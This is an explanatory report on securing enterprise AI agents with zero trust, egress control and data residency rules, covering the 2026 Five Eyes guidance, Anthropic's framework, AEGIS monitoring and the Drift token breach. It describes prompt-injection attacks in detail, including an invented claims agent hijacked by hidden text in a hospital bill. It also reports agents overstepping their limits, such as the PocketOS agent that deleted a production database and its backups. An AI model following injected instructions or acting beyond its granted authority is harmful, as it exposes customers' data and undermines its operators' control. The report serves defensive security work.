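# Zero trust, egress control and data residency as constraints on AI agents in enterprise networks

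## What zero trust, egress control and data residency are, and what agents change

Companies now give AI agents work that used to pass through several people and programs. An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal using software tools. Within one task it may read a mailbox, query a customer database, call an outside service and start a payment. Each of these requests to another program is a tool call. Zero trust, egress control and data residency rules, all older than agents, limit what these calls may do.

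Under zero trust, a company checks every request against identity, context and policy, even when it comes from inside the network. Egress control limits the outside destinations to which a machine or program may send data. Data residency is a commitment or legal duty to store data, and sometimes to process it, in a stated country or region. Security teams usually handle zero trust and egress control, while lawyers and procurement staff tend to handle residency, so one department can approve an agent that another would have stopped.

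### Zero trust

Companies traditionally defended their networks with a firewall at the perimeter. It kept outsiders out, but anyone logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of systems, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move from machine to machine with little to stop them. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised the case against this approach in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust".

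*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out the model that later guidance on agents cites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 800-207. It compares the older approach to network security to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area beyond it counts as safe. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoints as close as possible to the individual systems.

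Suppose an employee opens the personnel database from a company laptop. The request goes to a policy enforcement point, which allows or blocks traffic to the database. The enforcement point refers the request to a policy decision point, which has two parts. A policy engine grants or refuses access. A policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing any credential the session needs and instructing the enforcement point to open the connection, or later to close it. These instructions travel on a separate channel from the business data, so ordinary machines on the network cannot reach the decision point directly.

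The engine weighs several things:

- Identity covers the account, its rights and the way the requester logged in. The requester need not be human, since the NIST model also covers applications and other software that ask for resources.
- Device covers the state of the machine: its software versions, missing security updates, and whether the company manages it.
- Context includes the time, the requester's location, recent behaviour and reports of current attacks.
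- Policy sets the minimum that each resource requires, and a company can set it higher for sensitive data.

A company can treat these as a checklist and refuse a request if any item is missing, or combine them into a weighted score with a threshold. It can also judge each request alone or against the requester's history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. A system that keeps history can raise an alert when the number suddenly passes 100, while one that judges each request alone may miss the change because each request is acceptable by itself.

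Zero trust grants access per session, and the login check may have happened only "sometime recently". That is reasonable for a person at a desk, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in a session. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends a policy decision for each action instead.

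The 2020 model has two limits that matter for what follows. First, an enforcement point controls only what passes through it, so a check in front of a database cannot control what a program does with a record after reading it. Second, as Rose and colleagues state, an attacker with valid credentials or a malicious employee can still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach, though zero trust keeps them from reaching anything else.

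### Egress control

Once a program has a record, egress control limits where the program can send it. The strict form is default deny, in which the firewall refuses every outbound connection except those to an allowlist of permitted destinations. A payroll server might be allowed to contact only one bank and one tax office. Few companies could impose this on office staff, who need the open web, but it suits a program with a fixed job.

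How well an allowlist works depends on what the control enforcing it can inspect. A basic firewall checks IP addresses, but cloud services share and rotate these, so one permitted address may serve many unrelated sites. Companies therefore prefer to list domain names. They enforce the list either by reading the names in passing traffic or by requiring all outbound traffic to go through an egress proxy, a program that can inspect or refuse it.

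Reading site names from passing traffic is becoming less reliable. Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, but a TLS connection opens with a message, the Client Hello, that has traditionally carried the site's name in readable form. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) standardised a way to encrypt the name. In *Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), the security instructor Johannes Ullrich described the readable name as the one data leak that earlier improvements to TLS had left open. Encrypting it protects people on public networks but takes information away from company filters. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Taddei and Edwards, 2026) lists threat detection, network security controls and content filtering among the practices affected. A proxy avoids this problem if programs have no other way out of the network and must give it the site's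 name before it connects them.

Even a correct domain name doesn't show which customer's account a program is reaching. A file-sharing service may host millions of customers under one domain, and a program allowed to reach the company's folder there can often reach another customer's too. To tell the folders apart, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on. The company therefore sets up its own certificate authority (an issuer of the digital certificates by which sites prove who they are) and configures its machines to trust it. *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (Schneier on Security, 2019) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency warns that the main risk is abuse of that authority, since an attacker who controls it can issue false certificates that all those machines accept. Companies that prefer not to decrypt can still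 search metadata, such as source, destination and timing, for suspicious patterns. Rose and colleagues expected that network tools might be unable to read most of an enterprise's traffic.

Data-loss prevention software searches outgoing traffic, email or files for patterns such as card numbers, for confidentiality labels, or for copies of known documents. It needs readable text, so encrypted network traffic must be decrypted first. It finds only what it has been configured to detect, so a summary or Portuguese translation of a medical report will not match a fingerprint of the original.

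Traffic to an AI model is hard for all of these controls to handle. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) examine it in *Attestation is All You Need*, on the shared supercomputers that scientists use. The connection to the model is encrypted and allowlisted, and it carries large volumes of free text. Sensitive records in a prompt look like normal traffic because the connection is meant for sending text to the model. An insurer's connection to a model has the same problem. Decrypting the traffic would only partly solve it, because a reader of the prompt would still have to know which records the task required.

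### Data residency

The NIST model treats location as a fact about the requester. A policy may block connections from overseas addresses, or from a phone outside the home country. Data residency, by contrast, concerns where the data is, and the term covers commitments that vary widely in strength.

The weakest promise is to store data in a region, which means the saved copy sits on disks there. A vendor can keep this promise while computers elsewhere read the data. For example, a program in Virginia can read from a database in Frankfurt without any stored file leaving Germany.

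A promise to process data in a region is stronger than a promise to store it there, because it also fixes the location of the computers that work on the data. For AI, the most important kind of processing is inference, which means running a model on an input to produce an output. Inference needs expensive chips, so a vendor has good reason to send each request to whichever data centre has spare capacity. A contract that guarantees storage in Europe may therefore not restrict where inference happens. It may also not cover logs or the copies of data that support staff open when something breaks.

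Localisation is a state's requirement that certain data, or at least a copy of it, stay on its territory. Since 2015, for instance, Russia has required companies that collect its citizens' personal data to store it in databases inside the country. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no such general requirement. The GDPR allows a German company to keep its customer records in Ohio, provided it meets the conditions for a cross-border transfer.

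A cross-border transfer means making personal data available to a recipient in another country. The GDPR allows it if the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately, if a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contract terms binds the recipient, or in a few narrower cases. If an engineer at a supplier in India views a record stored in Frankfurt, that can count as a transfer even though the file never moved. Regulators have only begun to clarify when an agent's tool call counts as a transfer.

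A company can satisfy one of these and fail another. An insurer that sends claims to a processor in the United States on valid contract terms may comply with the GDPR and still break its promise to a corporate client that all processing would stay in Europe.

The security controls described above also raise residency questions. A decrypting proxy reads the traffic it decrypts, so a proxy service that runs in the United States processes European claims there. Zero trust calls for collecting as much information as possible about devices, traffic and access requests, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the logged traffic may contain private information. The logs need to be kept in a lawful location, as does the decision point, which companies with scattered offices often run as a cloud service.

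### What an agent changes

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that can make decisions and take action with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. An agent runs in a loop. Software gives a model the goal and a list of available tools, and the model returns a tool call. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the process repeats until the task is done.

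Conventional business software calls databases and outside services at points its programmers fixed. A claims program, for example, calls the same translation service every time, so an administrator can work out the necessary permissions and allowlist from its design. An agent chooses its steps at run time. To settle a claim, it may look up an exchange rate on the web, search a shared drive, or write a short script because a tool has failed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to a goal, and may find stray credentials and use them to gain further access.

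This makes the rules hard to write. Narrow rights make the agent stall on cases nobody foresaw, and broad rights lie unused until something goes wrong. Booth and colleagues asked the public how a company should set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. One answer so far is to confine the agent. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026, including strict network allowlists behind a monitored gateway. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The practices are mainly for organisations that train and test agents, where long unsupervised runs are common, but the agencies add that they can also apply to companies that deploy agents.

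Agents also cannot reliably tell instructions from data. A language model takes in the company's instructions, the user's request and any documents the agent has fetched as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to favour some parts of the stream over others, but it can still act on a sentence in a fetched document as if it were an instruction. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, which a single stream does not allow.

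Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself, since an email, a web page or a tool description can carry the text. The Australian guidance gives the example of a phishing email that leads a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware.

Developers train models to resist such text, and filters catch some of it, but the bodies that write security guidance do not want companies to rely on either defense. NIST published ten tenets for agent identity on October 27, 2026, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* quotes the agency's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, goes further in its *Response to NIST Request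 for Information* (2026). It argues that even a model that perfectly resisted injection would be a liability if it held excessive rights or used credentials that nobody could audit.

The last difficulty is that an agent acts with valid credentials. The decision point confirms that the account exists, that its rights cover the record and that the machine is in good order, and all of this remains true after an injection has taken control of the agent. Li and colleagues call this a hijacked authorised agent and write that "the defender's toolkit checks identity, but not intent."

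The 2020 model already described the risk that a thief with a working login could read what the login covers. It also covered the risk that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf. Such attacks are now easier to attempt. Stealing a login takes some effort, and many companies have spent years making it harder, but if an agent reads the company's incoming mail, anyone with the address can try to steer it.

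The check against past behaviour, which picks out the hundredth personnel record, ought to help here, but it helps much less when agents borrow people's logins. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group report that insurance companies have agents making claim decisions while logged in as human adjusters. The report gives no company names or count, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. The logs then attribute the agent's work to the adjuster, and anomaly detection suffers because it assumes that each credential belongs to one actor with steady habits. The foundation and NIST both want every agent to have its own identity, linked to the person or organisation it works for. That makes an agent's actions traceable and its access easy to cancel, but it does little to expose a single bad request from an agent that is authorised to make it.

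Li and colleagues propose checking what agents do as well. Their system, AEGIS, uses each agent's task to set limits on which files it may open, which destinations and tools it may use, and how much data it may move. It caught all four kinds of attack they built to test it. The limits alone caught 75 percent, and catching the rest required a layer that recognises known injection patterns. The attacks and workflows all came from scientific computing. An attacker who stayed inside the limits would still get through.

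### An invented example: a claims agent in Munich

In this invented example, a travel insurer in Munich uses an agent to process claims. A customer falls ill in Lisbon, comes home with a hospital bill in Portuguese and emails it to the claims address. The agent handles the claim in six steps.

1. **It reads the emailed claim.** Zero trust applies: an enforcement point in front of the mailbox checks that the agent may open this mailbox. That check covers the right to read and has no bearing on what the message contains, so this is where a prompt injection would enter.
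2. **It looks up the customer in a database in Frankfurt.** Zero trust matters most here, because the width of the agent's database rights decides how many customers a mistake can affect. The storage promise holds, though it stops protecting the record as soon as the agent has a copy.
3. **It sends text to an AI model.** Egress control has to permit the model's address. Residency depends on where inference runs and on who at the vendor can read the text. The workflow counts this as one step, but the agent goes back to the model after every tool call, so the model receives the email, the customer record and the translation in turn.
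4. **It calls a translation service in the United States.** The service's domain must be on the allowlist, and the insurer needs a legal basis for the transfer. Neither substitutes for the other. A network administrator can add the domain in a minute without knowing that the bill contains a diagnosis.
5. **It hands the payment to a second agent in the finance system.** This is delegation, the passing of authority to act from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. Zero trust requires the finance system to establish on whose behalf the request comes. The OpenID Foundation points out that at the end of a chain of four, the final service may learn only that the last agent is asking.
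6. **It emails the claimant.** Mail usually leaves through a mail server and bypasses the web proxy, so it needs an egress rule of its own. An allowlist of domains is of little use when customers may have an account with any provider. A rule that the recipient must match the address on the customer's file is better, and data-loss prevention can scan the text before it goes. Residency has little grip at this point, because the claimant chose the mail provider.

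Now suppose the claimant is dishonest and the hospital bill contains hidden text that leads the agent to look up a second customer and put that person's details in the closing email. The mailbox check passes, and so does the database check if the agent's account covers all customers, as a human adjuster's might. The model is on the allowlist, and its inference may run entirely within the EU. The email goes to the claimant's own address, which is the one on file. Data-loss prevention might flag an unexpected bank account number but would probably miss a home address or a diagnosis. A database permission that covers only the customer on the open claim would have stopped the second lookup, provided that something other than the agent had set which customer that was before the agent opened the bill.

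## The 2026 Five Eyes guidance: checking every action an agent takes

In the Munich example, the hidden text in the hospital bill worked because every check approved a request that the agent had the right to make. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on May 1, 2026, is relevant to this problem. The six agencies, including CISA and the NSA in the United States, belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement among five countries. They want companies to manage agents within their existing security programmes, following zero-trust principles.

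### Where the agencies expect agents to fail

Privilege risks, one of five classes of risk the agencies identify, come from giving an agent more access than its work requires. In their example, a company has an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's powers, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program to use its authority on their behalf.

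Design and configuration risks come from how a company sets up the system. The agencies give the example of an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds another supplier's scheduling component without a proper review and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on that stored approval, so it can call account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. Because the company's agents are poorly separated, the attacker can move on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

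The agencies call the stored approval a stale "allow". An approval granted at nine o'clock doesn't account for an email that hijacks the agent at ten.

The other classes are behaviour, structural and accountability risks. The agencies give two examples of behaviour risks. In one, an agent needs to write to many files to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, although the insider has no right to delete logs. In the other, an agent switches off security updates because its goal is to avoid restarts. Structural risks arise where many agents and tools depend on one another, so that one agent's planning error sends the rest into a loop of vague handovers. Accountability risks arise when logs are too scattered to show which agent caused an error, such as a wrong payment.

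### What the agencies ask for

Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with keys or certificates that no other agent shares. Agents and services should authenticate each other by mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present a certificate. The company should keep a registry that ties each identity to an approved role, and refuse any agent or key that is not in it. It should also regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, because some agents can start others.

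A central policy decision point then verifies identity and authorisation for each request. The agent has to supply a fresh cryptographic proof before a privileged call, and for high-impact actions it gets a credential only when it needs one. Under Appendix A, which lists prerequisites for using agents, companies should limit an agent's rights to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed" and withdraw any extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends.

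Isolation limits the damage when these checks fail. The agencies recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't erase the record of its actions.

The guidance also calls for a person to approve actions where errors would have serious consequences, such as system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress. It says the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Requiring approval for all egress would be impractical, because an agent whose model runs at a vendor sends data out at every step, and people who must approve hundreds of requests soon stop reading them. A more workable reading would require approval only for new destinations and leave the rest to an allowlist.

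Even without that difficulty, officials disagree about how much human involvement is practical. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports on an October discussion in Washington. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department, citing cutbacks, doubted that agencies could keep a person at every step. He put more weight on restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

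The guidance's advice on running agents is mostly about monitoring. It recommends that companies log prompts, tool calls and internal reasoning, look for gaps between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and use several independent monitoring systems.

Neither the main text nor Appendix A addresses where data is stored or processed. The agencies recommend data-loss prevention suited to agents, but this and egress approval concern whether data leaves, not which country it goes to. Their logging advice adds to the residency problem, because a full record of the Munich agent's prompts is another copy of the customers' hospital bills. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Jason Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, notes that the activity stream from Claude Cowork, the company's office agent, includes prompt content by default. He advises customers to finish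 any privacy review before they turn the stream on.

### Impossible or only tedious

The agencies make more than a hundred recommendations and do not rank them. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), announced on May 27, grades its controls in three tiers according to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they can secure them.

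The announcement calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a company that sells access-control software, calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and quotes a sentence from the guide that uses those names. The table follows Pomerium's version.

| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
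|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity, short-lived access tokens | Certificates, mutual TLS | Keys held in security hardware |
| Access rights | Rights by role, refusal by default | Rules that weigh context; extra rights for one task only | A new decision at every action; rights that expire when the work ends |
| Isolation | Each service accepts only callers its policy names | A separate sandbox (closed environment) for each agent | Hardware that protects data while programs use it |

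Only the top tier includes a decision at every action, and Pomerium describes that tier as aspirational for most organisations. The Five Eyes agencies recommend these checks for everyone. The Munich insurer would be expected to make them under either approach, because the top tier is also meant for regulated industries.

Anthropic proposes choosing between controls by asking whether each one makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Extra network hops, rate limits, unusual port numbers and SMS codes only make it tedious, and Anthropic expects them to fail against AI-driven attackers with "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost". *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a set of reading notes on the guide's opening pages, lists hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens, cryptographic identity and the absence of a network path as controls that pass the test.

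The test helps sort the agencies' long list of recommendations. A registry that refuses unknown agents takes away a capability, while the rate limits, trust scores and filters for injected text that the agencies also recommend only make an attack harder. These can still be worth having for other reasons. For example, a rate limit also interrupts a runaway agent that nobody has attacked.

In *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, Dick Hardt (2026) of the login company Hellō applies Anthropic's test to its own baseline. He points out that the Foundation tier's short-lived access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. Expiry limits how long a stolen token works but doesn't prevent theft, so by Anthropic's standard the control only makes an attack tedious. SANS, a security training organisation,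 likewise warns that attackers who hold a stolen token need neither the password nor the second login check.

Hardt proposes that the agent sign each request with a private key that never leaves its machine, so there is no reusable secret to steal. Hardt has drafted a protocol for this, *AAuth Protocol* (2026), and so has a stake in the argument. Version 11, of September 25, is an individual submission to the body that writes internet standards and has no formal standing. But Hardt is right about bearer tokens, and the agencies' guidance to require fresh proof before each privileged call supports a similar approach. Signing stops a thief who copies a credential, but if injected text has taken over the agent, the agent still holds the key and will sign the attacker's request.

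*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, in the newsletter Diffuser, questions the premise that attempts cost attackers almost nothing. It describes repeatedly hitting usage limits while experimenting with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and having to pay to continue. Attackers also pay for computing, so friction may still deter some of them. Anthropic's guide puts the cost of turning a published software patch into an attack as "measured in dollars", which would deter only attackers who expect to gain very little. With prompt injection, the victim pays most of even that cost. When the dishonest claimant in Munich writes one email, the insurer pays for the computing that acts on it.

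### Permitted and still wrong

The most serious objection to both documents is that an agent can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines terms for describing this problem. A permission is an operation that policy allows. A task grant gives an agent part of a user's authority for one piece of work, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step.

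*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) defines P as the set of actions that the platform permits and D as the subset of P that the agent's instructions assign to it. The danger lies in actions that are in P but not in D, which the software allows and only convention forbids. In the paper's test setting, two or more agents share infrastructure, and each has a written record of the resources it is responsible for. There is no attacker, and each agent can finish its work without touching another's resources. If an agent does touch them, the researchers let the action succeed and record it, because blocking it would have tested their access controls rather than the agent's behaviour. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether agents keep to what a person has authorised in ordinary language.

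A decision point that rules on every action usually checks only whether the action is in P. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* makes this criticism of Anthropic's framework. Authentication establishes who is acting, a sandbox limits what the running code can reach, and a list of approved tools limits which tools are available, but the platform still has to decide whether the action belongs to the task. Anthropic acknowledged the underlying problem in its announcement: "Traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions".

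An agent can cause damage without an attacker. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an accident at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses. An agent doing a routine task encountered mismatched credentials and responded by deleting the production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

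Clinton describes a milder case inside Anthropic. The company's agent for handling technical incidents could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer Claude model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before the on-call engineer arrived, then messaged a second agent that could write code and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Anthropic had never planned this, but every step was within the permissions it had granted. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what agents can reach and do, rather than rely on what today's model seems able to do.

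The case also shows how hard it is to be sure of such limits. Anthropic had rated the agent's exposure to untrusted content as "none" because it read only internal logs and chat, but production logs often contain text from outside users.

One response is to remove dangerous actions altogether. Clinton recommends this for deletion, because an agent cannot call a delete command that is not in its tool list. This passes Anthropic's test as long as the agent has no other way to delete the data. Clinton warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line may be able to use it to delete the same database.

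Removal doesn't help with actions that the agent must be able to take for some customers and not for others. For these, Agentic Mesh proposes a short-lived execution grant. It names the task, the permitted action, the resource, limits on the parameters and an expiry time, and a separate program checks it before carrying out the call. Hardt similarly argues that access to the payments tool is too broad a grant, and that a useful one would let the agent move at most $3,000, to a named payee, once, before Friday.

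Checking every action still requires working out what the task allows. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that derives a certificate of intent from the user's request. The software uses the certificate to compute a policy for the session, which can narrow the agent's existing rights but never widen them. It then hides the tools that the task doesn't need and checks each call, including its contents, against the policy. The design treats the agent's own plan as untrusted.

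AEGIS, Li and colleagues' system for setting limits by task, also protects those limits from tampering. It signs the list of what an agent may do and ties it to the agent's job number, so that an attacker can't substitute a looser list. A monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it runs. By default, it sends signed evidence every second to a central verifier, which can slow the job, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end it.

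Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. The Five Eyes agencies use "attestation" more narrowly, to mean proof that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code. A hijacked agent would pass that check, because an injection changes the text the agent reads, not its code.

AEGIS caught four attacks. Data-loss prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of them, and software that looked for unusual behaviour in each agent separately caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, though that is a small sample. Its protection is only as good as the list, so the AEGIS paper recommends that people review lists produced by a model or a template. AEGIS detects a violation only after it has begun. At the default setting, detection took about half a second, and the median amount of data that had left by then ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending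 on the attack.

### The Munich claim under the guidance

At step 2 the claims agent looks up the customer in Frankfurt. Under the agencies' advice, it presents its own certificate, the registry confirms its role, and the decision point approves or refuses each query. These checks would block an unknown program. They would also block the claims agent if the insurer had withdrawn its rights at noon, whereas a check only at start-up would not. But if the rule reads "claims agents may read customer records", they would not stop the lookup of the second customer, because the rule allows both lookups.

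Appendix A supports the narrower permission that would have stopped it, provided the insurer takes "exact resources" to mean one customer's record and not the whole database. The claims system could set that permission by matching the sender's address to a customer when the email arrives. Some honest claims will need more than one record, for example when two travellers shared the cost of a room. The database would then deny access, and an adjuster could decide whether to open one more named record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving people a limited choice like this after a rule has denied access.

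The same paper explains where to put the check. The software that runs the agent can track where each piece of text came from, so it can treat a request that originated in a hospital bill differently from one that came from an adjuster. But only a check at the database itself is sure to refuse a call that bypasses that software, so the insurer needs both checks. After-the-fact monitoring like that in AEGIS would be a poor substitute, because a name, an address and a diagnosis fit easily into 519 bytes.

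At step 5 the claims agent, which can't make payments, asks the finance agent, which can, to pay the claim. This makes a confused deputy problem possible. The finance agent can use mutual TLS and the registry to check who is asking, but not whether anyone has approved the claim. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents are prone to accept such requests because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends them a prompt.

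The agencies' best advice here is to allow delegation only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The finance system could then trace the request back to a claim. To be safe, it would also need the details Hardt asks for, which would limit the request to a single payment of a stated amount to the account on the customer's file. Even these checks would not reveal an inflated hospital bill, because the claimant supplies the amount. The agencies suggest requiring consensus among several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and human approval as well for high-stakes ones. Consensus is weak protection if the agents all read the same bill, since the same text may mislead them all.

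Suppose the fraud team freezes the claim after the claims agent has handed the payment to the finance agent. Checking each action would stop the payment only if the payment rule depends on the claim's status and the finance agent has not yet paid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a change like this freeze must interrupt agents in the middle of a task. It also warns of orphaned agents, which keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

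### Low-risk tasks and actual use

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would keep agents out of the Munich workflow. Yet in their introduction, they say agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 CISA, the NSA and NIST jointly listed ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents.

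Organisations are moving ahead with agents before the security work has matured. The US Social Security Administration has asked industry for input on a strategy that includes agents, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, though this is a long way from deployment. By July 2026, an internal agent at Anthropic was writing more than half of the code that staff and agents submitted for review. Many networks are poorly prepared, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that agents are arriving in companies that have not finished applying zero trust to their human users.

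Figures on the resulting harm come mostly from groups with a commercial interest in the subject. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 65 percent of enterprises reported at least one incident involving an agent, according to IT Brew. A survey by SailPoint, which sells identity software, found that 80 percent of organisations had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to NHIMG. Agentic Mesh cites a third survey, in which only 29 percent of respondents said they were prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as an incident or as beyond scope, so the surveys suggest that problems are common but don't establish how often agents cause them or how serious they are.

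Clinton argues that refusing requests for agents leads staff to connect them anyway, without the security team's knowledge and generally without an off switch. The agencies recommend starting with low-risk, "non-sensitive" tasks and widening access in stages as experience accumulates. This is sensible for a company that has such tasks, but the Munich insurer has almost none in its claims department, where even a claim for a lost suitcase contains a name, a home address and bank details.

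## The Drift breach: access tokens passed between systems

To settle a claim, the Munich agent needs credentials for the mailbox, the customer database and the AI model. Anyone who copies those credentials can use the same systems without going through the agent. In August 2025 thieves took the access tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other systems and used them to get into those systems directly. Drift, owned by the sales software maker Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Because the thieves had the tokens, they did not need to trick the agent into misbehaving with injected text.

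### What the tokens allowed

Drift connected to those systems through OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask a user to give one app access to an account on another. When a company's administrator approved a link to Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records, Salesforce gave Drift an access token to present with each request and a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expired. After that one approval, the link could work for months with nobody logged in. This suits a chat agent that answers visitors at any hour, but it left Salesloft holding working credentials for hundreds of companies.

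Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate. From March to June 2025 the attackers had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft stored source code. They downloaded code from several repositories and added a guest user, then got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens. The published findings do not explain how they first got into the GitHub account. Sam Curry, the security chief at Zscaler, a customer that lost data, said in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds of others.

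*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of customer records, including accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the exported text for passwords and cloud service credentials. Google's researchers concluded that the attackers' main purpose was to collect credentials.

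Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the theft of its Salesforce data. The company had put Drift on its website so that visitors could contact it. The attackers got into its Salesforce records on August 12 and spent several days finding out what was there and how much data they could request through the interface. On August 17 they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, which Cloudflare reconstructed from other logs. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

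Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) attributes the incident to a compromise of the app's connection, not a weakness in the platform. The attackers sent requests through the normal interface with valid tokens. The breadth of the access was a separate problem. An agent that chats with website visitors may need to create a support case and look up one customer, but it probably doesn't need to export every case on file.

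The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Salesforce wrote of "a small number of customers", and CyberScoop counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly disclosed an incident, more than 20 of them cybersecurity vendors. CyberScoop includes Okta among the 700, although the attackers failed to get into Okta's records, so the figure counts companies at risk rather than confirmed thefts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) later stated that attackers had compromised the applications of more than 700 entities, a stronger claim than Google's.

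The victims' egress controls could not have stopped the theft. Cloudflare's support cases were already in Salesforce's cloud, and they went from there to the attackers' servers without crossing Cloudflare's network. Storing the records in a particular region would not have helped either, since a valid token can be used from anywhere unless the service holding the data restricts it.

### Which defences held

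Okta, which sells login and identity software, had restricted access to its Salesforce records to authorised IP addresses. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) reports that the attackers tried to reach those records with a stolen Drift token and failed because they connected from an unauthorised address. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that the logs showed a "short burst of attempts". The evidence comes from Okta, which has products to sell, but the company also found that the attempts matched technical details Google had published.

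Okta's list limited where requests could come from, whereas an egress allowlist limits where data may go. Limiting the source of requests works well for a connection between two companies' servers, because a vendor's servers usually have a fixed range of addresses. The vendor has to publish the range, and the service holding the data has to be able to enforce it. Okta notes that Drift had published its addresses before the attack and that Salesforce supported the limits. Other Drift customers could therefore have set them too, but CyberScoop reports that many companies don't, because it is slow manual work. Okta cannot apply the limits everywhere, since many software vendors do not offer the feature.

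Limiting access to approved addresses would have been less effective if the attackers had sent their requests from Drift's own servers. They had already got into Drift's cloud environment, but nothing published shows whether they could have sent requests from an approved address. Hosted agents, which run on their vendor's servers, have a related problem. If the vendor uses the same addresses for all its customers, the list of approved addresses will admit requests that another customer's agent makes with a stolen token.

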